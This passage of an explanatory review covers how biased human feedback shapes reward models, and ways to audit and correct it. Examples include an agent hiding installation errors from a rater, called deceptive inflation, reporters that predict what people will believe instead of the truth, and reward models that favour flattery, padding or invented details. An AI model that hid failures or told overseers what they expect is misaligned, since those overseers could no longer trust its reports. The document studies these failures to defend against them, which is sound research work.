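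Allowing every possible corruption is extreme, so Everitt and colleagues also considered much more favorable assumptions. The agent could reach any state and stay there, good states were plentiful, and only a few states were corrupt. An agent that knew about the corruption and tried to maximize the true reward could still do almost as badly as possible. With 100 risky states, two of them corrupt, it could lose 99% of the available reward, because it settles on the state that looks best and cannot check whether that state is corrupt.

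In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent sees a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it has nothing to check an inflated reward against. It could avoid this problem by learning about the state from other states. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen what showering is worth. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn the true rewards if it can check every state either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states, where q is the largest number of states that could be corrupt. If at most two could be corrupt, checks from five different states are enough, because at least three will be correct and form a majority.

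For human feedback, the "places" could be the conditions under which people rate an answer. One condition is rating it as a user in a heated conversation, and another is rating it as an outsider who never sees the user's opinion. The participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues were all rating advice about their own side of a conflict, so adding a hundred more like them would not add a second place.

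A majority vote fails if most of the conditions share the bias. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that, without limits on the corruption, an agent can't tell a world with no corruption from one in which every state is consistently corrupt. They also suggest that human misjudgements probably need different assumptions from sensor faults.

An agent that can't check its rewards can partly protect itself by choosing at random among the high-reward states instead of always taking the highest. If good states are plentiful and at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, this loses at most about 6% of the reward. The method looks less promising against sycophancy, because flattering answers are probably a large share of the high-scoring ones.

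### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters often share a bias because they miss the same things. If they see everything and choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, unlimited comparisons determine the value of every course of action up to an added constant, which is enough to identify the best policy. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when raters don't see everything.

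In one example from Lang and colleagues, an AI agent has to install two pieces of software, and the rater sees only a log. The agent can add an instruction that hides error messages. When the log doesn't mention the second installation, the rater can't tell whether the agent skipped it or hid a failure. If the rater isn't suspicious enough, the agent learns to hide errors, which the researchers call deceptive inflation. A rater who is too suspicious causes the opposite problem, overjustification, in which the agent produces long logs that nobody wants to prove that it did the work.

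Lang and colleagues then suppose that the developer knows exactly what the rater believes on seeing each log. This helps, but it may not be enough. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was hiding errors. If the rater thinks these two cases are equally likely, the developer can learn only the average of their values from the feedback. An average of 5 fits values of 5 for both cases, but it also fits 15 for hiding errors and −5 for showing them. A policy trained on the second set of values would hide errors whenever it could. More generally, any change in values that averages to zero under each of the rater's beliefs leaves the feedback unchanged.

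Lang and colleagues compared ordinary training with training that takes the rater's beliefs into account, using four toy cases and a simulated rater. Ordinary training produced the wrong policy every time, while the other method produced the right one in three cases. They attribute one of those three to luck, because the feedback was consistent with more than one answer. They also prove that when the feedback does determine the values, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the result.

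But nobody could write down a rater's beliefs about every possible sequence of events, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose modelling what raters believe about a few features that matter to them. They mention an early experiment in which people watched video of a simulated robot hand and sometimes thought it was grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. A developer who knows what those people believed can attribute their approval to grasping rather than to hovering in front of the ball.

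In this model, a rater's score is the sum of the features the rater believes are present, each multiplied by how much the rater values it. If the developer knows the beliefs and the scores, it can find the values by solving linear equations. Suppose a rater misses a security vulnerability in a valid piece of code and gives the code 2 points. If the rater misses the vulnerability in every example, the scores are compatible with any value for vulnerabilities, even a positive one. But if the rater notices a vulnerability in just one example of otherwise similar code and gives it −5, the developer can infer that the rater values a vulnerability at −7 and correct the earlier score from 2 to −5.

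The evaluator doesn't have to be right about every example, as long as their beliefs about the examples, in combination, cover all the mixtures of features that can occur. The harder requirement is that the developer know both what the code contains and what the evaluator thinks it contains. Lang and Forré suggest using the internal representations of large AI models for this, and prove that the model of the evaluator's beliefs needn't match the evaluator's concepts exactly as long as it can express them. They haven't tested the proposal in experiments.

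Modelling raters' beliefs can correct only their mistakes about what happened. Many participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments described the flattering model as objective, which looks like a mistake of that kind. But if a rater knows an answer is false and prefers it anyway, anyone using the equations will correctly infer that the rater values flattery.

### Reporting the truth or predicting the rater

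A model trained on human labels can also learn to predict the labels instead of the truth. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. An AI system operates the vault and predicts what its camera will show. Some plans for operating the vault would protect the diamond, and others would let a thief take it while the camera shows a fake. The prediction model must in some sense represent the tampering, or it couldn't predict what the camera will show afterwards. The developers therefore train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on simple cases where people can be sure of the answer.

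Two reporters would do perfectly in training. The direct translator puts the prediction model's inferences into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer. They give identical answers whenever people can tell what happened, so their training loss is the same. They differ only on plans that would fool a person.

A truthful reporter and a human simulator, which predicts what raters will say, fit the training data equally well only if the labels are perfect. If people make even one mistake in the training data, the human simulator fits better because it reproduces the mistake. On the false-belief prompts, the truthful reporter would fit much worse than the human simulator.

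Christiano and colleagues think it plausible that direct translation is the most natural way to answer, since the prediction model already understands the situation, so training might not produce the human simulator. But they wanted a method that works even in the worst case, and researchers have found counterexamples to penalties meant to rule out the simulator. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, because a simulator gives the same answer to situations that look the same on camera. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how a reporter could vary its answers without making them more truthful. It could use the prediction model's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would consider possible.

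### Learning the bias from data

Biases follow patterns, so perhaps a model with enough data could learn them along with the values. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this with simulated people moving around small grids. Some looked only a few steps ahead, some misjudged risks, and some gave in to nearby temptations. A neural network learned how each person turned goals into moves, and the researchers then searched for the goals that best explained the moves. They scored each method by the share of the maximum true reward that a perfect planner would collect when pursuing the inferred goals.

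Armstrong and Mindermann's argument rules out identifying a shared bias from feedback without assumptions. Shah and colleagues always assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. In one version, they also gave their network 7,000 tasks with known goals. In another, they first trained the network to plan optimally, which amounts to assuming that people plan nearly optimally.

| What the method assumed about people | Share of maximum reward |
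|---|---|
| Consistent planning, plus known goals on 7,000 tasks | 89.5% |
| Consistent, nearly optimal planning | 86.4% |
| Optimal planning with random noise (fixed model) | 79.7% |
| Optimal planning (fixed model) | 67.0% |
| Consistent planning only | 2.6% |

Learning the bias beat both fixed models on average, but only with extra help. When the method assumed only that people plan consistently, it learned almost nothing about their goals, yet it predicted their behaviour best. For a simulated person who planned perfectly, it predicted 72.4% of moves in new grids, compared with 63.6% for the version that started from optimal planning. A developer who chose between these methods by predictive accuracy would therefore have picked the version that assumed only consistent planning.

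Shah and colleagues were lukewarm about their results because the neural network was an imprecise planner. When the person really was optimal, an exact planner that assumed optimal behaviour scored 98.1%, while the learned planners scored a little under 90%. But the exact planner's score fell to 8.7% when the person's choices were noisy, so it is only better for someone who already has roughly the right model of people.

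A bias can even be useful to an observer who models it correctly. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person could risk falling into a hole to reach one of two rewards. A rational person stays away from the hole whatever the rewards are worth, so the choice reveals nothing about the value of the rewards. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows about the optimism can learn what the person values.

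Ordinary feedback does not by itself provide either form of help used in the grid experiments. Known goals are clean feedback on related tasks. The other form depends on raters being close to optimal, and raters who are wrong 70% of the time are far from it.

### What breaks the tie

Developers have information that the ratings lack, namely their own decision about what they want. If they decide that true answers should beat false ones, they can rule out the explanations in which flattering answers deserve to win. The observed 34% is then compatible with true answers deserving to win anywhere from 66% of the time to every time. This establishes the direction of the bias but not its size, and it helps only where someone can tell which answer is true.

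The rest has to come from somewhere other than more ratings of the same kind:

- Trusted labels on some of the tasks can determine the size of the bias, provided that raters make the same kinds of mistake on the remaining tasks.
- Ratings made under different conditions can expose a bias if at least one condition is known to be free of it, or if the biased conditions are a minority.
- Knowledge of what raters saw and believed can correct mistakes about what happened, if the raters noticed each important feature at least some of the time.
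- An assumption that raters are usually right costs nothing, but gives the wrong answer wherever most of them share a mistake.
- Access to how a model reaches its answers could distinguish a model that reports what it knows from one that predicts what people will say, as Alice's reasoning would reveal whether she was looking at the cards or at Bob.

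## Finding out which bias the feedback carries

A rule that true answers should beat false ones helps only a developer who already suspects that the feedback favours flattery. A preference dataset can hold hundreds of thousands of comparisons, more than anyone will read, and it may have a bias that nobody has thought of.

A developer can find out what the feedback rewards without an answer key, by checking what the chosen answers have more of than the rejected ones. On the false-belief prompts, this would show that chosen answers agree with the user more often. But a preference for clear answers would show up in the same way as a preference for flattering ones, so a person still has to decide which patterns the model should learn. That is much less work than relabelling, because one decision can cover thousands of comparisons.

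### Sparse autoencoders

The search needs a list of features to count. Sharma and colleagues wrote down 23 in advance, which limited them to things they already suspected. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) instead took its features from inside a language model.

As a language model reads, it represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of several thousand numbers. A concept such as refusal may involve many of these numbers at once, which makes them hard to read directly. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that converts the list, x, into a much longer list of features, z, almost all of them zero. It then has to rebuild x from the few features that are active:

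x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed pattern of numbers that the autoencoder learns, each z measures how strongly that pattern is present, and b is a constant. Training makes the rebuilt list as close to the original as possible. Because only a few features can be active at once, many come to correspond to something that recurs in text, such as an apology or an emoji. Bhalla and colleagues' autoencoder had about 65,000 features, with around 128 active on a typical token. The features together accounted for 83% of the variation in the model's internal numbers on the data being audited.

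### Predicting what a dataset will teach

Bhalla and colleagues audited Dolci, a public dataset from the Allen Institute for AI with about 260,000 comparisons, built largely with heuristics and AI judges. Their main procedure has five steps:

1. **Cluster the features.** Autoencoders often split one behaviour into several narrow features, such as bold text in two different file formats. The researchers grouped features that tend to be active in the same texts, which gave 814 clusters.
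2. **Group the comparisons.** They sorted the comparisons into 512 groups according to which clusters were active in either answer, ignoring which answer had won. Sorting by the difference between winner and loser would have built the result into the groups.
3. **Score each comparison.** A feature counts as +1 if it is active on more than 1% of the tokens in the chosen answer but not in the rejected one, −1 in the opposite case, and 0 otherwise. A cluster's score is the average over its features.
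4. **Compare each group with the rest.** They subtracted the average score outside the group from the average inside it. This removes differences that run through the whole dataset, for example because chosen answers are longer and so activate more features.
5. **Repeat on two halves.** They kept a result only if it pointed the same way in both halves of the data.

Suppose a refusal cluster has ten features, and one group of comparisons concerns dangerous requests. In one comparison, six of the features are active only in the rejected answer and one is active only in the chosen answer, so the score is (1 − 6) / 10 = −0.5. If the group averages −0.20 and the rest of the data averages 0.01, the difference is −0.21. The audit then predicts that training will make the model refuse dangerous requests less often. The fourth step cancels out any preference that is equally strong in every group,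 so an auditor should also look at the overall averages.

The researchers also ran a prompt-based version, in which they selected comparisons by what the user asked and then measured how the chosen answers differed from the rejected ones. This can show whether a dataset rewards refusing dangerous requests or refusing harmless ones.

To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci with DPO and compared its answers before and after training. The feature-based predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the clusters changed (R² = 0.9), and the prompt-based predictions accounted for 58%. Bhalla and colleagues expected this gap, because many prompt clusters cover only about 0.1% of the data, or some 260 comparisons, and may be too small to change the model noticeably. Both figures somewhat overstate how well the predictions work. The test prompts came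 from Dolci itself, and the researchers used autoencoder features both to predict the changes and to measure them, so a change in behaviour that no feature captures couldn't lower the scores.

Direct tests of behaviour are better evidence. The feature-based audit found many comparisons in which the chosen answer complied with an unsafe request, and the trained model did worse on standard safety tests than it had before. The prompt-based audit predicted that the model would learn to go along with users' speculative physics, write questionable fan fiction, recognize which benchmark a question came from, and add links to answers on sensitive topics. All four became more common after training, and almost all the links were invented. (Bhalla and colleagues also tried to stop the model from learning these lessons, with mixed success.)

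### What human raters reward

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to seven datasets, most of them with human ratings. They turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes a text, and subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's. They then trained an autoencoder on these differences. It had only 32 features, about four of them active per comparison, and each described a way in which two answers can differ. A language model described each feature in words. The researchers kept a description only if a second model, working from the description alone, could tell better than chance which answer had more of the feature.

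They then estimated how each feature z affects an answer's chance of winning, while holding length constant:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β·z + γ·length difference))

The regression finds the α, β and γ that best fit the raters' choices. The table shows some of the results as percentage-point changes in the win rate. LMArena is the newer name for Chatbot Arena.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
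|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

LMArena voters and HH-RLHF crowdworkers have opposite preferences on harmful requests, so a developer who mixes the two datasets trains the model on contradictory feedback. *EvalTree* (2025) separately reports that when an automatic filter flagged exactly one of two answers as toxic, LMArena voters chose the flagged answer 50.9% of the time and the other answer 28% of the time, with the rest ties.

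The regression alone can't show that the −31 is a problem and the +19 is mostly harmless. Movva and colleagues read the comparisons behind the refusal feature, saw that many of the rejected answers had correctly refused toxic requests, and decided that the votes were wrong. They reversed the labels on the 1,000 comparisons where the feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the relabeled data. The model's accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%. Its other abilities did not get measurably worse.

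These features correlate with the raters' choices but may not have caused them. Where annotators had written down their reasons, 60% of the explanations matched at least one active feature, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive ones, so the features probably capture some real reasons. But as Movva and colleagues point out, a model can learn a pattern from the data even if that pattern played no part in the raters' decisions.

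### Editing an answer and scoring it again

Developers can have a reward model score as many answers as they like, which makes cause and effect easier to test. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, gave a language model two answers with different scores and asked which behaviours might explain the gap. Another model then added each proposed behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removed it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. An explanation passed if adding the behaviour raised the score and removing it lowered the score. The researchers trained the explaining model to prefer passing explanations to failing ones.

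After this training, 38 to 48% of its explanations passed in both directions, depending on the models involved, compared with 35 to 38% for GPT-4o without such training. More than half of the trained model's explanations still failed, so a plausible account of why an answer scored well needs testing before anyone relies on it.

The researchers identified six suspicious patterns in 50 pairs of answers scored by a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B: padding, polished wording, repeating the user's own details, bringing in neighbouring topics, assertive phrasing, and precise-sounding statements of uncertainty. GPT-5.5 helped filter out patterns that seemed to reflect real quality. The researchers then wrote the remaining patterns into losing answers and retrained the reward model to keep ranking those answers lower. This raised its score on a test of resistance to superficial tricks from 70.2%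 to 78.7%, but the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%. The targeted data accounted for more of the gain on a second bias test, where the score rose from 69.0% to 70.1% with ordinary data and to 74.5% with targeted data.

*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) used an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in place of clean feedback. A feature counted as a bias if adding it to an answer raised the reward but the judge preferred the answer without it. A language model proposed candidate features, and the search repeatedly kept the most promising ones and tried variations on them. At the end, the researchers checked by hand whether people would object to each remaining feature.

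They searched Skywork-V2-8B, which then ranked first on RewardBench 2. On questions about made-up events, adding invented details raised the reward by 2.52 points on average, enough for a 93% chance of being preferred under the Bradley-Terry formula. The judge preferred the invented details only 16% of the time. The reward model also often gave higher scores to text with three spaces between words. A high rank on RewardBench 2 gives only limited reassurance, because *UNMASK* (2026) found that length and formatting help predict the preferred answer in parts of the benchmark.

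The method can't find a bias that the judge shares, just as trusted labels can't correct a bias that the trusted raters share.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a search of this kind in deployed models. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began investigating its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included in the investigation. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175% since the launch, and mentions of "gremlin" 52%. OpenAI did not find these increases especially alarming at the time.

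The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, a few months later, and OpenAI checked where the goblins were appearing. One of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose, called Nerdy, came with instructions to be playful and undercut pretension. Nerdy produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The instructions partly explained the goblins, but not why they were becoming more common from one model to the next.

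OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to examine answers that the model had written during reinforcement learning. Codex compared answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same task that did not. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, because it tended to score the answers with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. Since the answers were to the same task, the difference could not be due to higher scores for tasks that call for goblins, such as fantasy stories.

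The signal applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI thinks that reused outputs helped the habit spread. The reward made goblins more common in the model's answers, some of those answers became fine-tuning data, and training on them made goblins more common still. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins, and the investigation added raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons to the list of tics. The explanation fits what OpenAI found, although the evidence is circumstantial because OpenAI does not report a comparison training run without the Nerdy reward.

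OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal, and filtered out training data that contained creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the habit persisted. It mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4, even though it never launched with a Nerdy personality. For Codex, OpenAI relied on a written instruction instead, which The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces. The instruction bans mentions of the listed creatures, and of animals in general, unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query.

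OpenAI traced the habit without any corrected labels, but only after people had noticed the strange word "goblin", which is easy to spot and count. A word search would not have found the problem if the same reward had favoured a slightly more flattering tone.

### What these searches miss

Some biases appear only in particular contexts. Lists had no overall effect on Skywork-V2-8B's rewards across a broad mix of prompts, but on how-to questions a list raised an answer's reward by 2.3 points. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy searched 20 topics they had chosen themselves and found candidate biases in only 7. They would have missed any bias confined to a topic outside those 20.

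A search for biases can miss some of them. Movva and colleagues' features achieved on average 67% of a reward model's improvement over guessing, so about a third of what the reward model could predict about raters' choices went undescribed. The triple spaces were found partly by luck, because one sampled answer contained a typing error that led the search from spelling mistakes to repeated words and then to extra spaces. Biases involving correctness are particularly hard to find from embeddings, which probably don't record whether an answer is right. Movva and colleagues therefore left out questions with objectively correct answers, which are the ones where raters can fall for a persuasive mistake.

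A model may already have a bias before it trains on the comparisons, and an audit of the preference data can't detect that bias. Bhalla and colleagues' model was already quite sycophantic before it trained on Dolci's comparisons, and they found few clearly sycophantic examples in those comparisons outside physics. As its title indicates, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) points to pretraining as an even earlier source.

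Partly legitimate patterns are the hardest to judge. OpenAI found that most uses of "frog" were appropriate, so a filter for every creature word would have removed good data. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy confirmed a bias toward suggesting a mental health professional to a user distressed by a conspiracy theory, which many developers would want a model to do. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasized sustainability usually lost because sustainability had nothing to do with the question. The raters were probably right in those cases, and reversing their labels would make the data worse. But a reward model could learn to penalize sustainability even where it is relevant.

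Agreement with the user raises the same difficulty. Bhalla and colleagues want to reduce deference to false premises while keeping politeness and justified agreement. Distinguishing deference from justified agreement requires a grader that can identify when the user is right, like the one Bhattacharjee and colleagues used. A developer may not have such a grader for questions that are too hard for the available raters.

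## Subtracting a known bias from the reward

Once a developer has named a bias and can measure it, the simplest correction is to charge for it. For a reward model that favours long answers, this means

r′ = r − k × (number of words)

where k is the undeserved reward per word. Suppose answer A has 400 words and a reward of 3.0, and answer B has 150 words and a reward of 2.5. With k at 0.004, A drops to 3.0 − 1.6 = 1.4 and B to 2.5 − 0.6 = 1.9, so B wins. But longer answers often contain more useful information. If half the effect of length is real quality, k should be 0.002, and the two answers tie at 2.2.

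The flawed data can show that rewards rise by 0.004 per word but not how much of that rise is a mistake, so the right k has to come from elsewhere. (Removing one bias can also strengthen another, which the next section covers.)

### Estimating the effect from scored answers

A common version subtracts a fixed 0.001 points per character. But reward models use different scales, so the same penalty can overcorrect one model and barely affect another. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, estimate the effect of length from the reward model's own scores. They score a large batch of answers, fit a smooth curve of reward against length, and subtract the curve's value at each answer's length from that answer's reward. To get the curve, they fit a straight line around each length, giving the most weight to answers of nearly the same length and little weight to outliers.

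If answers of about 400 words average 2.8 and answers of about 150 words average 1.8, then A is 0.2 above the curve and B is 0.7 above it, so B scores higher after the correction. The method needs only scored answers and a feature that a program can count, not quality labels. Calibrating 300,000 answers took 30 seconds on one processor.

The method assumes that average quality doesn't depend on length, so it treats the whole slope as bias and, in the example, sets k to 0.004. A developer can scale the curve down, for instance by half, but the scores don't show which fraction to use.

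Huang and colleagues tested 33 reward models on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. Their best version, which applied the fixed penalty before the calibration, raised accuracy by 3.11 points on average, and the largest drop was about one point. They also used calibrated rewards to choose training pairs for DPO. Compared with uncalibrated rewards, this raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with a fixed set of reference answers, by about 9.5 points for Llama-3-8B and 7 points for Gemma 2 9B. These win rates were length-controlled, or statistically adjusted to remove the advantage of longer answers, so the measure rests on much the same assumption as the method.

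Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) repeated the test with a reward model called FsfairX in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*. For Gemma, calibration raised the length-controlled win rate from 55.3% to 60.6% but lowered the raw win rate from 58.6% to 51.3%.

They also found a trade-off on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can ignore style. The better answer has the more elaborate style in the Easy comparisons, and the worse answer has it in the Hard comparisons. The overall figure also includes a third, intermediate set.

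| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | None | 88.43% | 49.82% | 71.33% |
| FsfairX | Fixed length penalty | 82.39% | 59.55% | 73.02% |
| FsfairX | Local regression | 59.64% | 80.07% | 71.28% |
| GRM | None | 86.68% | 45.68% | 67.95% |
| GRM | Fixed length penalty | 84.00% | 51.25% | 68.94% |
| GRM | Local regression | 69.52% | 66.96% | 68.89% |

With local regression, FsfairX gained 30 points on the Hard comparisons and lost 29 on the Easy ones, so its overall score did not change. It had favoured elaborate answers even when they were wrong, and the correction made it penalise them even when they were right. The milder fixed penalty did better. The best k for FsfairX on this benchmark is evidently between zero and the full slope, but finding that out requires the benchmark's correct answers.

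### Removing a direction from the reward model

A bias can also be measured inside the reward model, whose last step is usually a weighted sum of its internal numbers for an answer, h: r = w·h plus a constant. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, construct pairs of answers that differ in one respect, such as verbosity. They average h over the verbose answers, subtract the average over the concise ones, and scale the result to length one. This gives a direction, p, which they then remove from every new answer:

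h′ = h − α(p·h)p

Here p·h measures how far h extends along p, and α sets the strength of the correction. With α at 1, nothing is left along p, and the operation is called null-space projection. For example, if h is (2, 1) and p is (0.6, 0.8), then p·h is 2 and h′ is (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along p. The effect on the reward is

r′ = r − α(w·p)(p·h)

This is the same subtraction as before, with p·h in place of the word count and α(w·p) in place of k. The reward model's weights supply w·p, so the developer doesn't have to guess the scale. The flawed data lacked the judgment that a verbose correct answer and a concise correct answer to the same question deserve the same reward. The researchers supply that judgment by constructing pairs of such answers. They need no preference labels, though for this test they had to check that the answers were correct.

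Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on grade-school maths problems. The table shows how often a correct answer outscored an incorrect one. The concise correct answers and the incorrect answers were about 170 to 185 words long, and the verbose correct answers averaged 477.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer | Verbose, after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
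| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, rewarded length rather than correctness, so its accuracy fell to about chance once the length bias was removed. The four newer models often score a concise wrong answer above a verbose right one, because their developers overcorrected when they curated the training data to remove the preference for length. An ordinary length penalty would make this worse.

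This reversal is easy to miss. On RewardBench 2, these four models' rewards still rose with length (rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47), perhaps because longer answers there are often better. A developer who looked only at the correlation would conclude that the models favour long answers and would adjust the rewards in the wrong direction.

Projection removed the bias against hedging more completely. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the reward models' accuracy dropped by 22.6 percentage points on average. Projection brought the drop close to zero for every model. The corrected models still favoured confident wording on questions where they had ranked the right answer first, and usually favoured hedged wording on the others, so projection preserved useful information about certainty.

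Reward models also favour options in certain positions, such as the first or last in a list. Projection significantly reduced this bias in three of the five models on multiple-choice questions. For DeBERTa on maths questions, the standard deviation of accuracy across positions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points, but for Skywork-Llama-8B it stayed at about 7.6. Removing the length, position and hedging directions together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2, which measures general ability, only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

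It is still unclear how strong the correction should be. In another test, Fein and colleagues added a stated confidence of low, medium or high to each answer and measured how well the confidence level the reward model favoured correlated with the answer's correctness. With α at 1, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but fell from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. With α at 0.5, the correlation for Skywork-Llama-8B stayed at 0.35.

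Projection can reduce length bias among answers to the same prompt better than a single curve fitted to all prompts. Some prompts call for long answers, so length and reward can be related differently across prompts than within one. Policy training depends on the relationship within a prompt, and so does best-of-N selection, in which the reward model picks the highest-scoring of several answers to one prompt. On AlpacaEval, local regression, which fits a single curve, reduced the correlation between length and reward across all prompts from 0.32 to 0.04, but the average correlation within a prompt was 0.12, slightly higher than the 0.10 without correction. Projection reduced the average within-prompt correlation to 0.04. When the reward models picked the best of 64 answers to each maths problem, accuracy was 62.8% with projection, 62.1% with no correction and 61.2% with local regression.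 Nearly all of projection's gain came from DeBERTa, and the newer models hardly changed.

### Editing neurons and weights

Shinoda and colleagues proposed CIRM, a method that corrects several biases at once by acting on individual neurons. They counted five features in 500 examples from RewardBench: length, paragraph breaks, words shared with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. They then found the neurons whose activity rose or fell most consistently with each feature. When the reward model scores a new answer, CIRM holds those neurons at their median values, so that differences in the five features have less influence on the reward.

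CIRM avoided most of the trade-off on RM-Bench, partly because it changed little in the models. In FsfairX it held fewer than 0.1% of the neurons fixed. Accuracy on the Hard comparisons fell from 49.8% to 49.0%, and the model still scored the longer answer higher in about 63% of comparisons when labelling new training data. In GRM it held 1.7% of the neurons fixed, and overall accuracy rose from 68.0% to 68.6%. After DPO on data labelled by the corrected reward models, raw win rates on AlpacaEval rose by 1.5 to 2.7 points in three of four combinations and fell by 0.6 in the fourth. CIRM needs some labels of quality, because the researchers used the same 500 examples to choose how many neurons to hold fixed.

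Editing the weights w has the same effect on the reward as editing h. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, make a separate edit for each of several attributes, including length, formatting, confidence, hedging and sycophancy:

w′ = w − λ · (w·C / C·C) · C

C is the direction in which h varies with the attribute. If C has length one, this is the projection formula with λ in place of α. To find C, the researchers train a small encoder on preference comparisons. They link each attribute to one of the encoder's outputs, using measured differences between answers and rewrites that change only that attribute, such as a longer and a shorter version of the same answer.

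BiasReducer then chooses which edits a new dataset needs. It ranks the attributes by how strongly the rewards vary with them and by how much each edit would change the scores, which requires no preference labels for the new dataset. Choosing λ does require labels, because the method picks the value that changes rewards the most while keeping the loss of accuracy on held-out comparisons from the original dataset within a set limit. That limit is reasonable if those comparisons are mostly sound. But if the raters preferred flattery, removing the reward for it would lower agreement with their choices, and the limit would stop the edit before it fully removed the bias.

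Across five reward models, the version that combines several edits raised average accuracy by 8.3 points on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons, 18.0 points on a set of human votes in which style conflicts with the preferred answer, and 6.9 points on JudgeBiasBench, which tests for several biases. The first two gains are weak evidence of better overall accuracy, because those tests contain only cases where style favors the worse answer. Local regression raised FsfairX's accuracy by 30 points on the same Hard comparisons without improving its overall accuracy.

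Results from policy training are more informative. Liu and colleagues trained two small models by reinforcement learning, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge. With the edited reward, Qwen3-4B's answers averaged 285 words instead of 331, and their quality rose from 4.29 to 4.53 out of 10. Llama-3.2-3B's answers also became shorter, their quality stayed about the same, and the model's sycophancy score fell from 0.11 to 0.03.

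### Discouraging the bias during training

The methods so far correct a finished reward model. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, try to prevent the reward model from learning the bias at all. In their method, DIR, every comparison needs a preference label and a label for the bias, such as whether the chosen answer is the longer one. A small second network tries to predict the bias label from the difference between the two answers' h. The reward model trains on the preferences as usual, but pays a penalty when the second network succeeds:

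penalty = average log-probability of the correct bias label − average log-probability of bias labels taken from other comparisons

Suppose half the chosen answers are longer. If the second network gives the correct label a 90% probability every time, the first average is −0.11, the second is −1.20, and the penalty is about 1.10. If the network can only give each label a 50% probability, the penalty is zero. The penalty estimates an upper limit on the mutual information between h and the bias label, a measure of how much knowing one tells you about the other. Unlike a penalty on correlation, it can detect nonlinear relationships.

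The reward model's correlation between length and reward on RM-Bench fell only modestly, from 0.533 to 0.468. Training a policy with this reward model still produced better results than the alternatives, raising Llama-3.1-8B's average over nine benchmarks from 62.8% to 66.2%.

In the formatting test, Li and colleagues added comparisons that falsely marked bold text or a list as better. Although these made up only about 2% of the training data, an ordinary reward model then preferred bold text 89% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. DIR brought these figures down to 51% and 52%, close to the ideal of 50%.

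### Why sycophancy is harder

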